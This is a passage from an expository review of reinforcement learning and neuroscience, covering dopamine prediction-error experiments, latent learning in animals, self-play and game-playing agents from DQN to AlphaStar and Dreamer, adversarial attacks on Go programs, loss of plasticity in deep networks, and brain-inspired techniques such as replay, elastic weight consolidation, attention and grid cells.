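Two studies in *Nature* in 2025 extended the idea from the size of rewards to their timing. An agent with one discount factor can assign the same value to a small reward soon and a large reward later. With a factor of 0.5 per second, one drop after one second and two drops after two seconds are both worth 0.5. A second predictor with a factor of 0.8 values them at 0.8 and 1.28, so the two predictions together distinguish them.

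Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, trained eight mice on four odours, each signalling water after a different delay, from 0.6 to about 9.4 seconds. Some of the 50 dopamine cells they analysed responded strongly only to the odour for the shortest delay, while the responses of others faded gradually as the delay grew. The cells' discount factors, meaning the fraction of a reward's value that remains after each second of delay, averaged 0.56 with a standard deviation of 0.21. The researchers could work out from the cells' combined responses how long the mouse would have to wait. They also recorded 43 of the cells while the mice watched a virtual corridor move past. A cell's discount factor in one task correlated with its factor in the other (r = 0.45), which suggests that the factor depends partly on the cell and not only on the task.

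The timing of the mice's licking did not correlate with the discounting of their cells. The cells' time scales are also short. Even a cell with a discount factor of 0.9 per second would value a reward a minute away at less than 0.2% of an immediate one. The brain may use longer horizons in other tasks, but a squirrel could not learn to hide nuts for the winter from signals like these, and probably inherits much of the urge.

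In *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons* (2025), Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues identified 43 dopamine cells in six mice and asked whether the cells together represent how likely each amount of reward is at each delay. In a thesis on the same work, Sousa (2024) describes an algorithm that learns this joint distribution and adapts its code to the rewards available. Such a map would let an animal change its choices without relearning. For example, it could favour a small, certain meal now when starving, but risk waiting for a bigger one when well fed.

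*Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues, 2025) reports a dopamine signal that did not reflect reward. Mice heard a cloud of tones and went to a left or right port depending on whether the tones were mostly low or mostly high. Near the front of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps to select actions, dopamine followed reward as expected. In the tail of the striatum, dopamine rose when the mouse moved towards the side opposite the recorded half of the brain, and it did not respond when a reward was larger or smaller than usual.

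The researchers interpret the tail signal as an action prediction error, the difference between what the animal does and what it was likely to do. The signal shrank as the mice learned the task and grew again when white noise replaced a familiar sound. Stimulating these dopamine fibres while a mouse was choosing made it more likely to choose the same way after the same sound. Mice without the fibres learned more slowly and never did as well, although they moved just as fast.

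A signal like this strengthens whatever the animal already does, good or bad. In Greenstreet and colleagues' model, it could not support reward-guided learning by itself, but it helped when the reward signal first steered the animal towards the right choices. So reward is still necessary in this system, but the resulting habit comes partly from repetition.

### Looking forward or looking back

All the refinements above assume that animals predict rewards from cues. Jeong and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, proposed that animals instead look back from a reward to find what came before it. On this view, dopamine signals that something important has happened and that its cause is worth learning. Jeong and colleagues ran eight tests of the two theories and reported that the results of every test, in every animal, went against the TD account and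 fitted their own. In one test, they gave mice sugar water at random moments with no cue. The dopamine response grew with experience, but the TD error should not grow if the reward stays just as unpredictable.

Suppose a light comes on 100 times and juice follows it 50 times. An experimenter can add 50 more drops of juice, either without warning or after a second cue such as a tone.

| Extra juice | How often juice follows the light | How often the light came before the juice |
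|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 100% |
| 50 drops without warning | 50% | 50% |
| 50 drops after a tone | 50% | 50% |

An animal that looks back should lose interest in the light equally in both of the last two cases. TD learning predicts a difference between them, because the error at the light depends on how much the light raises the animal's expectation of reward. Drops without warning raise that expectation at every moment, so the light adds less to it. Drops that follow a tone leave the expectation before the light almost as low as it was, so the light should keep most of its effect.

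Qian and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind and found that unsignaled drops weakened the response more than signaled ones, as TD learning predicts. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* offers another explanation: animals may come to treat the light and the tone as the same kind of thing, since both lead to the same reward. If so, every drop follows a cue of the same kind, which protects the response to the light. This is plausible, but it makes the backward-looking theory harder to refute. Cues that animals do not confuse with each other would give a cleaner test.

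*A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* supports the TD side with evidence from the brain's wiring. When researchers stimulated cells in the striatum that send signals back to the dopamine cells, the dopamine cells' response matched the difference γV(now) − V(a moment ago). If value stays constant, this difference is slightly negative, and more so at higher values. With γ = 0.9, a steady value of 1 gives −0.1 and a steady value of 2 gives −0.2. During long stimulation, dopamine did settle below its normal level, and it was lower when the stimulation was stronger. This is good evidence that the circuit can compute a TD error, but it does not rule out that animals also learn by looking back.

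This dispute matters less to engineers than its intensity suggests, because in both theories the animal learns about reward from experience. But if the backward-looking theory is right, the brain's method is closer to working out causes than to updating a table of values, and engineers who copy the brain should give more weight to world models.

### How far the dopamine evidence goes

Schultz (2024), in *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization*, makes the most ambitious claim about these cells, that they push animals towards better and better rewards. A reward that is better than predicted excites the cells and raises the prediction, so the same reward excites them less the next time and the animal needs a better one to get the same excitement. Part of the evidence is that monkeys and rodents repeat whatever makes their dopamine cells fire. Rats will press a bar for electrical stimulation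 of dopamine pathways, and Schultz and colleagues noted in 1997 that rats often choose it over food and sex. So the signal drives behaviour strongly, even when the behaviour is bad for the animal.

But the animals in all these experiments could already see the light, hear the tones and move to the lever or the port. They learned what a signal meant, when the reward would come and how to respond. A TD error in the brain is therefore a good reason to include RL in a design for AGI, but it is not evidence that animals learn to see from reward. It has even less bearing on how people acquire language or reasoning, which experiments on mice cannot test.

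Botvinick, Wang and colleagues (2020) are enthusiastic about reinforcement learning (RL) as a theory of the brain, but in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and Its Neuroscientific Implications* they concede that until recently it offered little guidance on how the brain represents what it perceives. Deep networks, which researchers had mostly trained on labelled examples, have been much better models of those representations. A direct test of whether the brain needs reward signals to learn them would be to silence the dopamine signal in young animals with otherwise normal visual experience and see whether they still learn to recognise objects.

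### Learning without reward

In 1930 the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik put three groups of hungry rats through a maze once a day. One group always found food at the end, one never did, and the third found food only from the eleventh day on. The rats that always found food made steadily fewer wrong turns, while the other groups improved much less. But the day after the third group first found food, its errors fell to about the level of the rats that had been eating there all along. Psychologists call this latent learning, because the rats had learned the maze without showing it.

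A model-free agent would need many more runs to catch up. The rats seem to have learned the layout first and used it once they had a reason to. Leaving the maze may have been a mild reward for the unfed rats, but if that had taught them to take the shortest route, they would have taken it before the food appeared.

Sensory preconditioning tests the same ability more simply. An animal sees cue A followed by cue B, with no reward. Later, B leads to juice, and then the experimenter presents A alone. A simple TD learner still gives A no value, because every value was 0 when A and B appeared together and A was absent when B gained its value. Yet dopamine cells respond to A, as *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* explains, so they must receive a prediction that the animal made by linking the two experiences.

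Dopamine may even help form the link. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) measured dopamine in rats during both stages. Its release followed the rats' errors in predicting the neutral cues in the first stage, which involved no reward, and their errors in predicting reward in the second. If this holds up, the brain's best-known reward signal is partly a signal for learning to predict events in general.

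Silver and colleagues' view is compatible with these results, since it allows an agent to learn from its predictions, and a rat that knows the maze will find food sooner. But the results count against the narrower idea that reward drives all learning. They fit better with the view that an agent should first learn how its world works and then use reward to decide what to do in it.

### Abilities present at birth

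Some abilities need no learning, such as the burrowing of Zador's deer mice. The psychologists Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk found another example around 1960, when they placed young animals on a sheet of glass with a solid surface just under one half and a deep drop under the other. Chicks, lambs and young goats, some only a day old, stayed off the deep side, whereas an animal that had to learn this from reward would need to fall first.

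Inherited abilities can also resist correction by experience. In 1956 Eckhard Hess fitted newly hatched chicks with goggles whose prisms shifted everything they saw about seven degrees to one side. When they pecked at a small target, they missed by that amount. Chicks with plain goggles scattered their pecks around the target. Over the next few days, the pecks of both groups became more tightly clustered, but the chicks with prisms still pecked to one side of the target.

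Chicks did not evolve to correct for prisms that shift their vision sideways, because no such shift occurs in nature. People who put on similar prisms correct their reach within minutes. A skill that an engineer builds into a machine could be fixed like the chick's or adjustable like the person's, and a machine meant for varied circumstances would need the adjustable kind.

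## Agents trained from reward alone

Machines allow a cleaner test than animals of how far learning from reward alone can go. Researchers can't remove what a chick inherits, but they can start a network from random weights and list exactly what they gave it. Several teams have run such tests since 2013, almost always in games.

### Atari

In February 2015, Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind reported in *Nature* results for the deep Q-network (DQN) on 49 Atari games. The network received the last four screen images and estimated a value for each joystick action. The reward was the change in the game's score, clipped to +1, 0 or −1 so that the same settings would work whether a game counted in ones or in thousands. A separate network was trained from scratch for each game, on about 38 days' worth of play.

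Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* gives the scale the team used, on which random play counts as 0 and a professional games tester as 100:

100 × (DQN's score − random score) / (tester's score − random score)

If random play earned 100 points in some game and the tester earned 1,100, a DQN score of 850 would be 75% of the way from random play to the tester's score. DQN scored above 75% on this scale in 29 of the 49 games. It scored 0% on Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to climb down ladders and jump a rolling skull to reach a key before earning any points.

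The first version, in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), already trained on stored past experience. This technique, called "experience replay", turned out to be essential.

Some of DQN's success came from its designers' choice of a network that detects the same small patterns everywhere on the screen, which suits games made of small moving objects. Liang, Machado and colleagues (2015), in *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*, built similar assumptions into a fixed set of simple features and used RL only to adjust the weight of each feature. Their method was competitive with DQN, which suggests that a good part of what looked like learning to see came from the network's structure, at least on these games.

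### Self-play in Go, chess and shogi

The version of DeepMind's AlphaGo that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 had started by imitating human experts. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random moves and had no human games at all. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a single network that takes in the board and its recent history and gives two outputs, a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Training repeats a cycle:

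1. Before each move, the program searches 1,600 possible continuations. At every point in a continuation it follows the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average of the network's estimates for the positions found so far beyond that move. U is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the probability the network gave the move and N is the number of times the search has already tried it.
2. The program picks its move in proportion to how often the search tried each one. It plays both sides until the game ends, and the rules determine the winner.
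3. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities get closer to the search's choices, and its estimates of the winner get closer to the actual results.
4. The improved network guides the next round of searches.

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B 20%. After 11 tries of A and one of B, A's bonus is proportional to 0.6/12 = 0.05 and B's to 0.2/2 = 0.1, so the search tries B next unless A's results are clearly better. If B leads to good positions, it might end up with 1,200 of the 1,600 tries. The network is then trained to give B 75% instead of 20%, so when a similar position comes up, the next search will start with B and can use its tries to explore what follows. The network's estimates of the winner are checked against real results; otherwise, the search would only amplify the network's mistakes.

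After three days of training and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger network, trained for 40 days and 29 million games, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which used the same algorithm but had human data and hand-made features.

The team also trained the same kind of network to imitate human experts. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught player became stronger than it within a day. AlphaGo Zero did not master "ladders" until late in training, although these long capturing sequences are among the first things human beginners learn. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, attribute its strength to no longer being limited by human knowledge, and for Go the evidence supports them.

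AlphaGo Zero still relied heavily on searching ahead. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games, the full program was rated 5,185 and the network without search 3,055. The search requires a perfect model of what each move does, which the rules of Go provide.

Later in 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, applied nearly the same method, now called AlphaZero, to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. In 100-game matches, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72 against the chess program Stockfish, won 90 and lost 8 against the shogi program Elmo, and beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 to 40. In chess it examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, because its network focused the search on the most promising moves.

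Besides the rules, the designers gave AlphaZero a network shaped to fit a board, the typical number of legal moves (to set how much it explored) and a limit on the length of games. DeepMind's later program MuZero matched AlphaZero by searching with a model it learned from play instead of the rules, so the rules matter less than they might seem to.

*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on RL in games, credits AlphaZero as the first to show that a program can be both general and strong. Only the algorithm is general, however. Its developers trained a separate network for each game, so the network that beat Stockfish at chess could not play Go.

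### Opponents and changing worlds

AlphaZero was rewarded only for winning at a board game. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) used hide-and-seek, which is a better test of whether earning a simple reward requires abilities that nobody specified. One to three hiders and one to three seekers moved around a simulated space with walls, boxes and ramps. At each step, each hider earned +1 if all the hiders were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers earned the opposite. Agents were penalized for leaving the play area but not rewarded for touching objects. For the first 40% of each game, the seekers could not move and no agent earned any reward.

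At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to push boxes together and lock them in place as a shelter. After 75 million more, the seekers learned to climb in by ramp, and 10 million games later the hiders learned to drag the ramps to the far edge and lock them there before building. The researchers expected no new strategies after this. But by 380 million games, the seekers were using a locked ramp to get on top of a box and then "surfing" the box to the shelter. The simulator allowed this because agents could push themselves along without touching the ground. The hiders responded by locking every box first.

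This is good evidence that a simple reward can lead to tool use and a division of labour. Each side's progress gave the other a new problem slightly harder than those it could solve, so the reward never stayed out of reach for long. The pebble collector with its half-built quarry had no such sequence of problems to learn from.

Fewer of the stages appeared when the starting layouts varied less, and training failed altogether with much smaller batches of experience. The agents received the positions and speeds of visible objects directly, so they never had to learn to see. When Baker and colleagues tested them on new tasks such as navigation and construction, earlier training at hide-and-seek helped on several, but the advantage over training from scratch was modest.

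DeepMind's XLand, a simulated 3D world described in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021), varied the goal as well as the layout. Each player sees a first-person view and a description of its own goal. Goals combine a few relations, such as being near, holding or seeing something. For example, a player might meet its goal either by holding a purple sphere while near a yellow one or by seeing an opponent. The player receives a reward of 1 at every step on which its goal is met.

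The final agents trained on about 700,000 games. Each agent took about 200 billion steps, or roughly 850 years at XLand's speed of 900 steps in two minutes. Training on a fixed mix of tasks failed, so the team built a system that kept generating new tasks to suit the agents' current abilities.

The agents earned some reward on every test level that a person could solve, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag that they had never encountered, though earning some reward is much easier than playing well. They often succeeded through general habits, such as moving objects around until they happened to meet the goal. Training them for another 100 million steps on one new task (about five months of play, or 30 minutes on the team's computers) could improve them greatly, whereas agents trained from scratch on the same task often learned nothing.

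A later XLand agent, AdA, learned new tasks much faster. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) compares it with human players on 30 hand-written tasks unseen in its training, with several tries at each. AdA improved with more tries on over 80% of the tasks, and on most tasks its scores rose at least as steeply as people's, especially over the first few tries. Its weights did not change during the test, so the improvement had to come from its memory of earlier tries. Slow learning from reward had produced an agent that learns quickly, as evolution did with animals. But AdA showed this fast learning on puzzles made from XLand's objects and rules, and there is no sign that it extends to anything else.

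### What reward lacked in StarCraft

StarCraft II is a war game in which each player gathers resources, builds an army and sees only part of the map. A game lasts about ten minutes and takes thousands of actions, each chosen from about 10²⁶ possibilities. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes DeepMind's AlphaStar, which ranked above 99.8% of human players. AlphaStar first learned to imitate 971,000 recorded human games, then trained by RL for 44 days against a league of earlier and rival versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

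The team removed human data in stages to see how much it contributed. They ran these tests on one map and one match-up, with at most 10 billion steps of RL, and set the rating scale so that a bot that never acts scores 0.

| Use of human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None, RL only | 149 |
| Imitation only, no RL | 936 |
| Imitation first, then RL | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for straying from human play | 1,400 |
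| The same, with rewards for following strategies from human games | 1,540 |

The game's own "very easy" bot rated 418. By the usual Elo formula, the agent trained without human data would beat that bot about one time in six. Training with reward after imitation added only 84 points when nothing kept the agent's play close to human play. The large gains came when human games continued to guide what the agent tried.

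Vinyals and colleagues explain this as a problem of exploration. An agent that fights well on the ground will do worse at first if it builds aircraft, because it hasn't learned to use them. Random variation is very unlikely to produce the thousands of correct steps needed to make aircraft useful. Human games gave AlphaStar examples of the strategy.

This comparison is the most direct measurement so far of what reward alone was missing in a hard game, but it comes from one small set-up. More experience might have closed some of the gap. OpenAI Five beat professional players at Dota 2, a comparably complicated game, after learning from self-play without human games. Its designers instead supplied their knowledge by writing detailed rewards for progress within a game, simplifying some of the rules and coding certain decisions by hand.

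### Learning a model, and learning how to learn

DreamerV3 deals with scarce reward by learning a world model and training an actor and a critic on sequences that the model generates. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023; revised version in *Nature*, 2025) reports that DreamerV3 performed well on more than 150 tasks with the same settings. DreamerV3 was also the first program to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft from scratch.

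To get a diamond in Minecraft, a player has to cut wood, make tools, mine stone and iron, and smelt the iron before digging out the diamond. DreamerV3 had about 100 million steps, or about two months of play. The set-up rewarded it for each of twelve milestones along the way and let it craft an item with one action and break blocks quickly. Twelve rewards spread over thousands of actions are still sparse, and earlier methods had failed with similar help. But nobody has shown that DreamerV3 would find diamonds if it were rewarded only for the diamond.

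Its successor, Dreamer 4, described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), works without some of that help. It uses ordinary mouse and keyboard controls, with which experienced human players need about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions to get a diamond. It learned entirely from a fixed set of recorded human play, and a written sequence of sub-tasks guided it during testing. Its results are therefore better evidence about learning by prediction than about learning from reward.

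Another line of work uses reward to improve the learning rule itself. People wrote the update rules for all the agents above. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) replaces those rules with a second network. This network receives a record of an agent's predictions, actions and rewards, and outputs targets towards which the agent's policy and predictions should move. Many agents learn by this rule in many games at once, and the researchers adjust the second network to increase the agents' rewards.

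*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) asked whether such a system could find alternatives to basic ideas like the value function and TD learning. In the 2025 version, the agents' predictions came to track things that an ordinary value function does not distinguish, such as upcoming large rewards and how undecided the agent would soon be.

The rule the system found from 57 Atari games scored 13.86 on those games, where the human tester scores 1, and beat every rule designed by people. It is more impressive that the same rule worked well on sets of games that were not used to find it, including the difficult dungeon game NetHack, and that a rule found from 103 environments did even better. This weakens the objection that people will always have to design the learning algorithm, but people still chose the games and the architecture, and each agent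 still learned its own game from scratch.

No 2026 result for agents trained without human data seems to go clearly beyond these. Ineffable, which Oh has since joined, is the company most committed to producing one.

### Simulators, scores and chosen tasks

The board-game and XLand agents had far more experience than any animal gets in a lifetime. AlphaZero played 21 million games of Go, which would take a person playing ten games a day about 5,700 years. Simulators make this possible because they run fast, in thousands of copies, and restart after every mistake. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* explains that robots lack these advantages because it is hard to keep a half-trained robot safe, reset the scene and supply rewards in real time.

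The agents also had a score that a computer could calculate instantly and without dispute, such as whether they had won at Go or were holding a purple sphere. But somebody has to look at the kitchen in "Reward is enough" to judge whether it is clean.

None of these agents learned a language or became competent outside the range of tasks that people had set. The lack of language is not a failed prediction of the reward-is-enough hypothesis, which predicts an ability only where the environment requires it, and nothing in these worlds required language. The experiments have therefore not tested the hypothesis where doubts about it are strongest. They do show that reward can produce superhuman skill without human examples when the agent can practise almost without limit and easier successes lead to harder ones. When easier successes do not lead to harder ones, reward alone can do very badly,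 as it did for the version of AlphaStar trained without human games.

### Skills that break

Stooke and colleagues note that game-playing agents often cope with new maps and new opponents but can fail catastrophically when the goal changes. Smaller changes can also make an agent fail. In 2017, researchers at Vicarious, Dileep George's former company, trained a deep RL agent on Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of bricks. When they moved the paddle slightly up the screen, a change a person would hardly notice, the agent's score collapsed. The researchers were promoting a rival method and had a reason to look for such cases, but the failure was real. The agent had learned which movements worked with that exact picture, and it could earn its reward without understanding how the ball bounced.

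Programs that play Go at a superhuman level can still have weaknesses that a poor player can exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, a Go program that learned mainly by self-play, as AlphaZero did. They trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Amateurs could easily beat this opponent. It won by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring, which KataGo evaluated as safe until it was too late to save.

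The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs that the attacker had never played against. Human experts could learn it and win without a computer's help. KataGo remained vulnerable even after training to defend against it.

Self-play is the likely cause. An agent that plays only against itself learns about the positions it tends to reach, and this agent had no reason to build such rings. The reward was correct, but in millions of games the agent had never lost because of this mistake. AlphaStar's league partly addressed this problem by including "exploiters", agents that train only to find weaknesses in the main agents. But AlphaStar's designers did not measure how well it would hold up against a person who played it repeatedly to look for a flaw.

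### Networks that stop learning

An agent could correct such weaknesses if it kept learning after training ended, but standard deep networks are bad at this. They can suffer from catastrophic forgetting, in which learning a new task overwrites what they learned from an old one, and from loss of plasticity, in which they gradually lose the ability to learn.

Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues demonstrated the second problem in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), and *Nature* published a later version in 2024. They trained a network on thousands of tasks in a row, each requiring it to tell two kinds of photograph apart. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% by the 2,000th, about the same as a network with no hidden layers. The later tasks were no harder, so the decline came from the network.

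These tasks used labels instead of reward, but RL agents face the same difficulty even when the game doesn't change. As an agent's policy improves, it reaches new situations, so the data it learns from keep changing. Other researchers had already found that early learning can impair an RL agent's later learning.

Training normally begins with small random weights, which make the units of a network respond in varied ways. It does this only once. Over a long run, many units stop responding to any input, others come to duplicate one another, and some weights grow so large that further learning is slow. Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps supplying fresh units. After each ordinary update, it does the following:

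1. It estimates how useful each unit is from how strongly the unit responds and how much weight the next layer gives to its output.
2. It picks out a tiny fraction of the least useful units, leaving out any that are too new to judge.
3. It gives those units new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero, so that the replacement doesn't disturb what the network currently does.

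With 1,000 eligible units and a replacement rate of one in 10,000 per update, the method replaces one unit every ten updates. That was enough to keep the network learning through thousands of tasks. The method also helped in a simulation where a four-legged robot had to keep walking as the ground became more or less slippery. Standard training did well there at first and then got worse.

The method slightly resembles evolution, since it combines random variation with selection, and gradient descent then improves whatever survives. Researchers do not yet know whether it is the best approach. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) shows that deep networks whose units only add and scale their inputs do not lose plasticity. Such networks can represent only straight-line relationships, so the paper proposes units that behave almost linearly but still let the network learn curved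 ones.

Neither remedy is designed to prevent forgetting, and continual backpropagation could even erase a unit that the agent would need later. An agent learning from the lifelong streams of experience that Silver and Sutton propose would have to keep learning and remember what it had learned, and OaK depends on networks that can do both.

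## Brain-inspired parts tested in machines

Animals keep learning for years and forget little of what they learned before, and AI researchers have borrowed from neuroscience to give machines the same ability. Two questions matter for any borrowed part: did the idea come from research on the brain, and does the machine get worse without it? Engineers answer the second by ablation, which means removing one part, keeping everything else the same and measuring the difference. Answering the first means tracing the idea's history, which is often messy.

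### Replaying and protecting memories

DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games, stored its last million steps in memory. Each entry recorded a situation, an action, the reward and the next situation. DQN trained on random samples of these entries, a method called replay. Successive screens in a game are nearly identical, so a network that trains on them in order keeps adjusting to its most recent experience and loses what it learned earlier. Replay mixes old and new experience and lets the network learn from each step several times.

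Hassabis and colleagues write that theories of memory directly inspired experience replay. In the theory they describe, the hippocampus records an event after a single exposure and repeats the pattern of activity during sleep and rest, which lets the neocortex learn slowly from a mixture of events. But Long-Ji Lin had used experience replay in RL by 1992, three years before the best-known version of that theory appeared, and he did so to learn more from each experience. Neuroscience probably encouraged DQN's designers, but researchers could also arrive at replay without it.

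When its designers switched replay off, DQN's score fell from about 317 to about 10 on Breakout and from about 1,089 to 373 on Space Invaders.

Replay works only while the old data are still available. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is for cases where they are gone. When a mouse learns a task, some of the tiny spines on its neurons that receive signals grow, and they stay enlarged for months while the mouse learns other things. Hassabis and colleagues report that reversing the growth makes the animal forget. In 2017 James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind turned this into a rule for networks. After learning task A, the network learns task B by minimising

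Error on B + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ* is the value of weight i after task A, Fᵢ measures how much performance on A depends on that weight, and λ sets how strongly to protect the old task. The penalty acts like a spring pulling each weight back towards its old value, with stiffer springs on the more important weights. Suppose two weights are 0 after task A, and training on task B alone would move both to 1. If B's error is ½(w − 1)² for each weight and λ is 1, each weight settles at 1/(1 + F). A weight with F = 9 settles at 0.1 and a weight with F = 0.25 settles at 0.8, so most of the change happens in the weight that matters less for A.

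The biology suggested protecting some connections more than others, but the formula also follows from a standard statistical argument that uses what the network learned from A as the prior for B. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on ten Atari games learned in turn. With ordinary training, the agent's total score across all ten stayed below the human score for a single game, because learning each new game erased what it had learned from the last. With EWC, the agent learned to play several games, though it did worse than ten separate networks would have. EWC also does not address the loss of plasticity that Dohare and Sutton found, and could worsen it by making the weights it protects harder to change.

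### Convolution and attention

Convolutional layers have the best-documented origin in neuroscience. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex of cats that responded to an edge at a particular angle in one small part of the view, and other cells that responded to the same edge anywhere in a slightly larger area. A convolutional layer copies the first kind of cell by sliding a small filter across the image to detect one pattern everywhere. A pooling step then copies the second kind by keeping the strongest response in each neighbourhood, so the pattern's exact position matters less.

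Connecting every pixel of a 100 × 100 image to 10,000 units takes 100 million weights, while a 5 × 5 filter that produces the same number of outputs needs only 25 because it reuses them at every position. Engineers added this reuse to the brain-inspired design. As far as anyone knows, the brain has no way to copy the strength of one synapse to thousands of others.

Machines can also recognize images without convolution if they have enough training data. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google cut images into patches and fed them to a transformer, which has very little built-in knowledge of images. After training on about a million images, it did somewhat worse than good convolutional networks, but after pretraining on hundreds of millions, it matched or beat them. So convolution builds in useful knowledge, but a network without it can compensate by training on more data.

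Attention is the disputed case. A transformer's attention layer lets each word in a text collect information from the others. To process "it" in "The cup fell off the shelf and it broke", the network compares a list of numbers computed for "it" with a list for each other word and gives each pair a score. It then turns the scores into shares that add up to 100%. If the only candidates were "cup", with a score of 2, and "shelf", with a score of 0, their shares would be 88% and 12%, and most of the information passed to "it" would come from "cup".

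Hassabis and colleagues trace attention in AI to research on primate vision, which concentrates on one region of a scene after another. Some networks imitate this by taking a series of "glimpses" of an image and choosing where to look next, and one of them learned to ignore irrelevant objects in cluttered scenes. But the attention that led to the transformer came from translation software. In 2014, Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues let a network look back at the original words so that it didn't have to compress a whole sentence into one fixed list of numbers. The transformer's designers, in 2017, mainly wanted a network that could process all the words at once and therefore train faster. Their network compares every word with every other, unlike a primate, which attends to one thing because it cannot process everything.

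A better argument for a link between transformers and the brain is based on memory. John Hopfield's networks of the early 1980s, which drew on neuroscience, retrieve a stored pattern from a partial or similar one. In 2020, researchers showed that transformer attention is equivalent to one step of retrieval in a modern version of these networks. This shows that the two are similar, but not that designing a transformer required knowledge of the brain.

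Whatever its origin, attention helps on some tasks and hurts on others. In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) tested a tiny puzzle-solving network with attention and with a simpler layer in its place. Replacing attention raised accuracy on very hard Sudokus from 75% to 87%. On large mazes it lowered accuracy from 85% to zero, even though the version without attention had more weights.

### Ideas that went from machines to brains

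Marc Bellemare, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos at DeepMind proposed distributional RL in 2017 on mathematical grounds, three years before recordings from dopamine cells showed something similar. For each action, their agent, C51, estimated the probability of each of 51 possible total rewards. It still picked the action with the highest average total, but its median score over 57 Atari games was 178% of the human tester's, compared with 79% for DQN.

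Distributional learning looks less valuable in ablation tests. Matteo Hessel and colleagues combined six improvements to DQN in an agent called Rainbow, then removed them one at a time. Without the distributional part, the agent matched the full version for the first 40 million frames and then fell behind. Performance dropped more when they removed a form of replay that repeats surprising experiences more often.

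The second example is learning to learn, in which practice on one kind of problem makes a learner faster at new problems of that kind. In the 1940s the psychologist Harry Harlow showed monkeys pairs of unfamiliar objects, one of which always hid food, and gave them six tries with each pair. At first the monkeys learned each pair slowly. After hundreds of pairs they needed only one try, because they used the result of their first choice to decide which object to pick in the other five.

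Jane Wang and others at DeepMind, who had already trained networks to do this, argued in 2018 that the prefrontal cortex works in the same way. Their model has two kinds of learning:

1. A TD error, playing the part of dopamine, slowly adjusts the weights of a recurrent network (one that carries its own activity forward from step to step) over many related tasks.
2. The network receives its last action and last reward as inputs, so it can use its activity to keep track of what has worked in the current task.

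The researchers froze the network's weights after training. It still solved new versions of Harlow's problem, so the fast learning must have taken place in its activity. In another task, good choices depended on knowing which first move usually led to which second situation. The network behaved as if it were planning with a model, although it had been trained with a model-free method. DeepMind's later agent AdA also adapted to new puzzles through its activity, without changing its weights.

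The model explains how a slow reward signal could build a fast learner, which fits the view that intelligence comes mostly from learning from reward. But the network learned fast only on tasks related to those it had trained on, and its match with monkeys' behaviour doesn't prove that the prefrontal cortex works the same way. To test that, researchers would have to disrupt dopamine and prefrontal activity separately and see whether slow and fast learning can be impaired independently.

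### Grid cells

Grid cells are neurons in the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus. Each one fires when an animal is at any of many points that form a pattern of equilateral triangles across the floor. Neuroscientists think grid cells help with path integration, in which the animal keeps track of its position by adding up its movements.

In 2018 Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind used supervised learning, with no reward, to train a recurrent network on path integration. The network received the speed and turns of a simulated animal and had to predict the activity of simulated place cells, which each fire in one part of the enclosure. About a quarter of the 512 units in one layer developed grid-like patterns, but only when training included dropout, which silences units at random so the network can't depend on any one of them.

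Banino and colleagues then put this network inside a deep RL agent that moved around simulated 3D rooms and earned reward for finding a goal. After reaching the goal, the agent stored its grid activity there and used it to head straight back, taking shortcuts through doors that had been closed before. It did better than an agent given place cells instead of grid cells, and better than an expert human player. Silencing the most grid-like units hurt its performance more than silencing the same number of other units. The brain-like grid pattern, which nobody had designed into the network, seemed to help the agent navigate.

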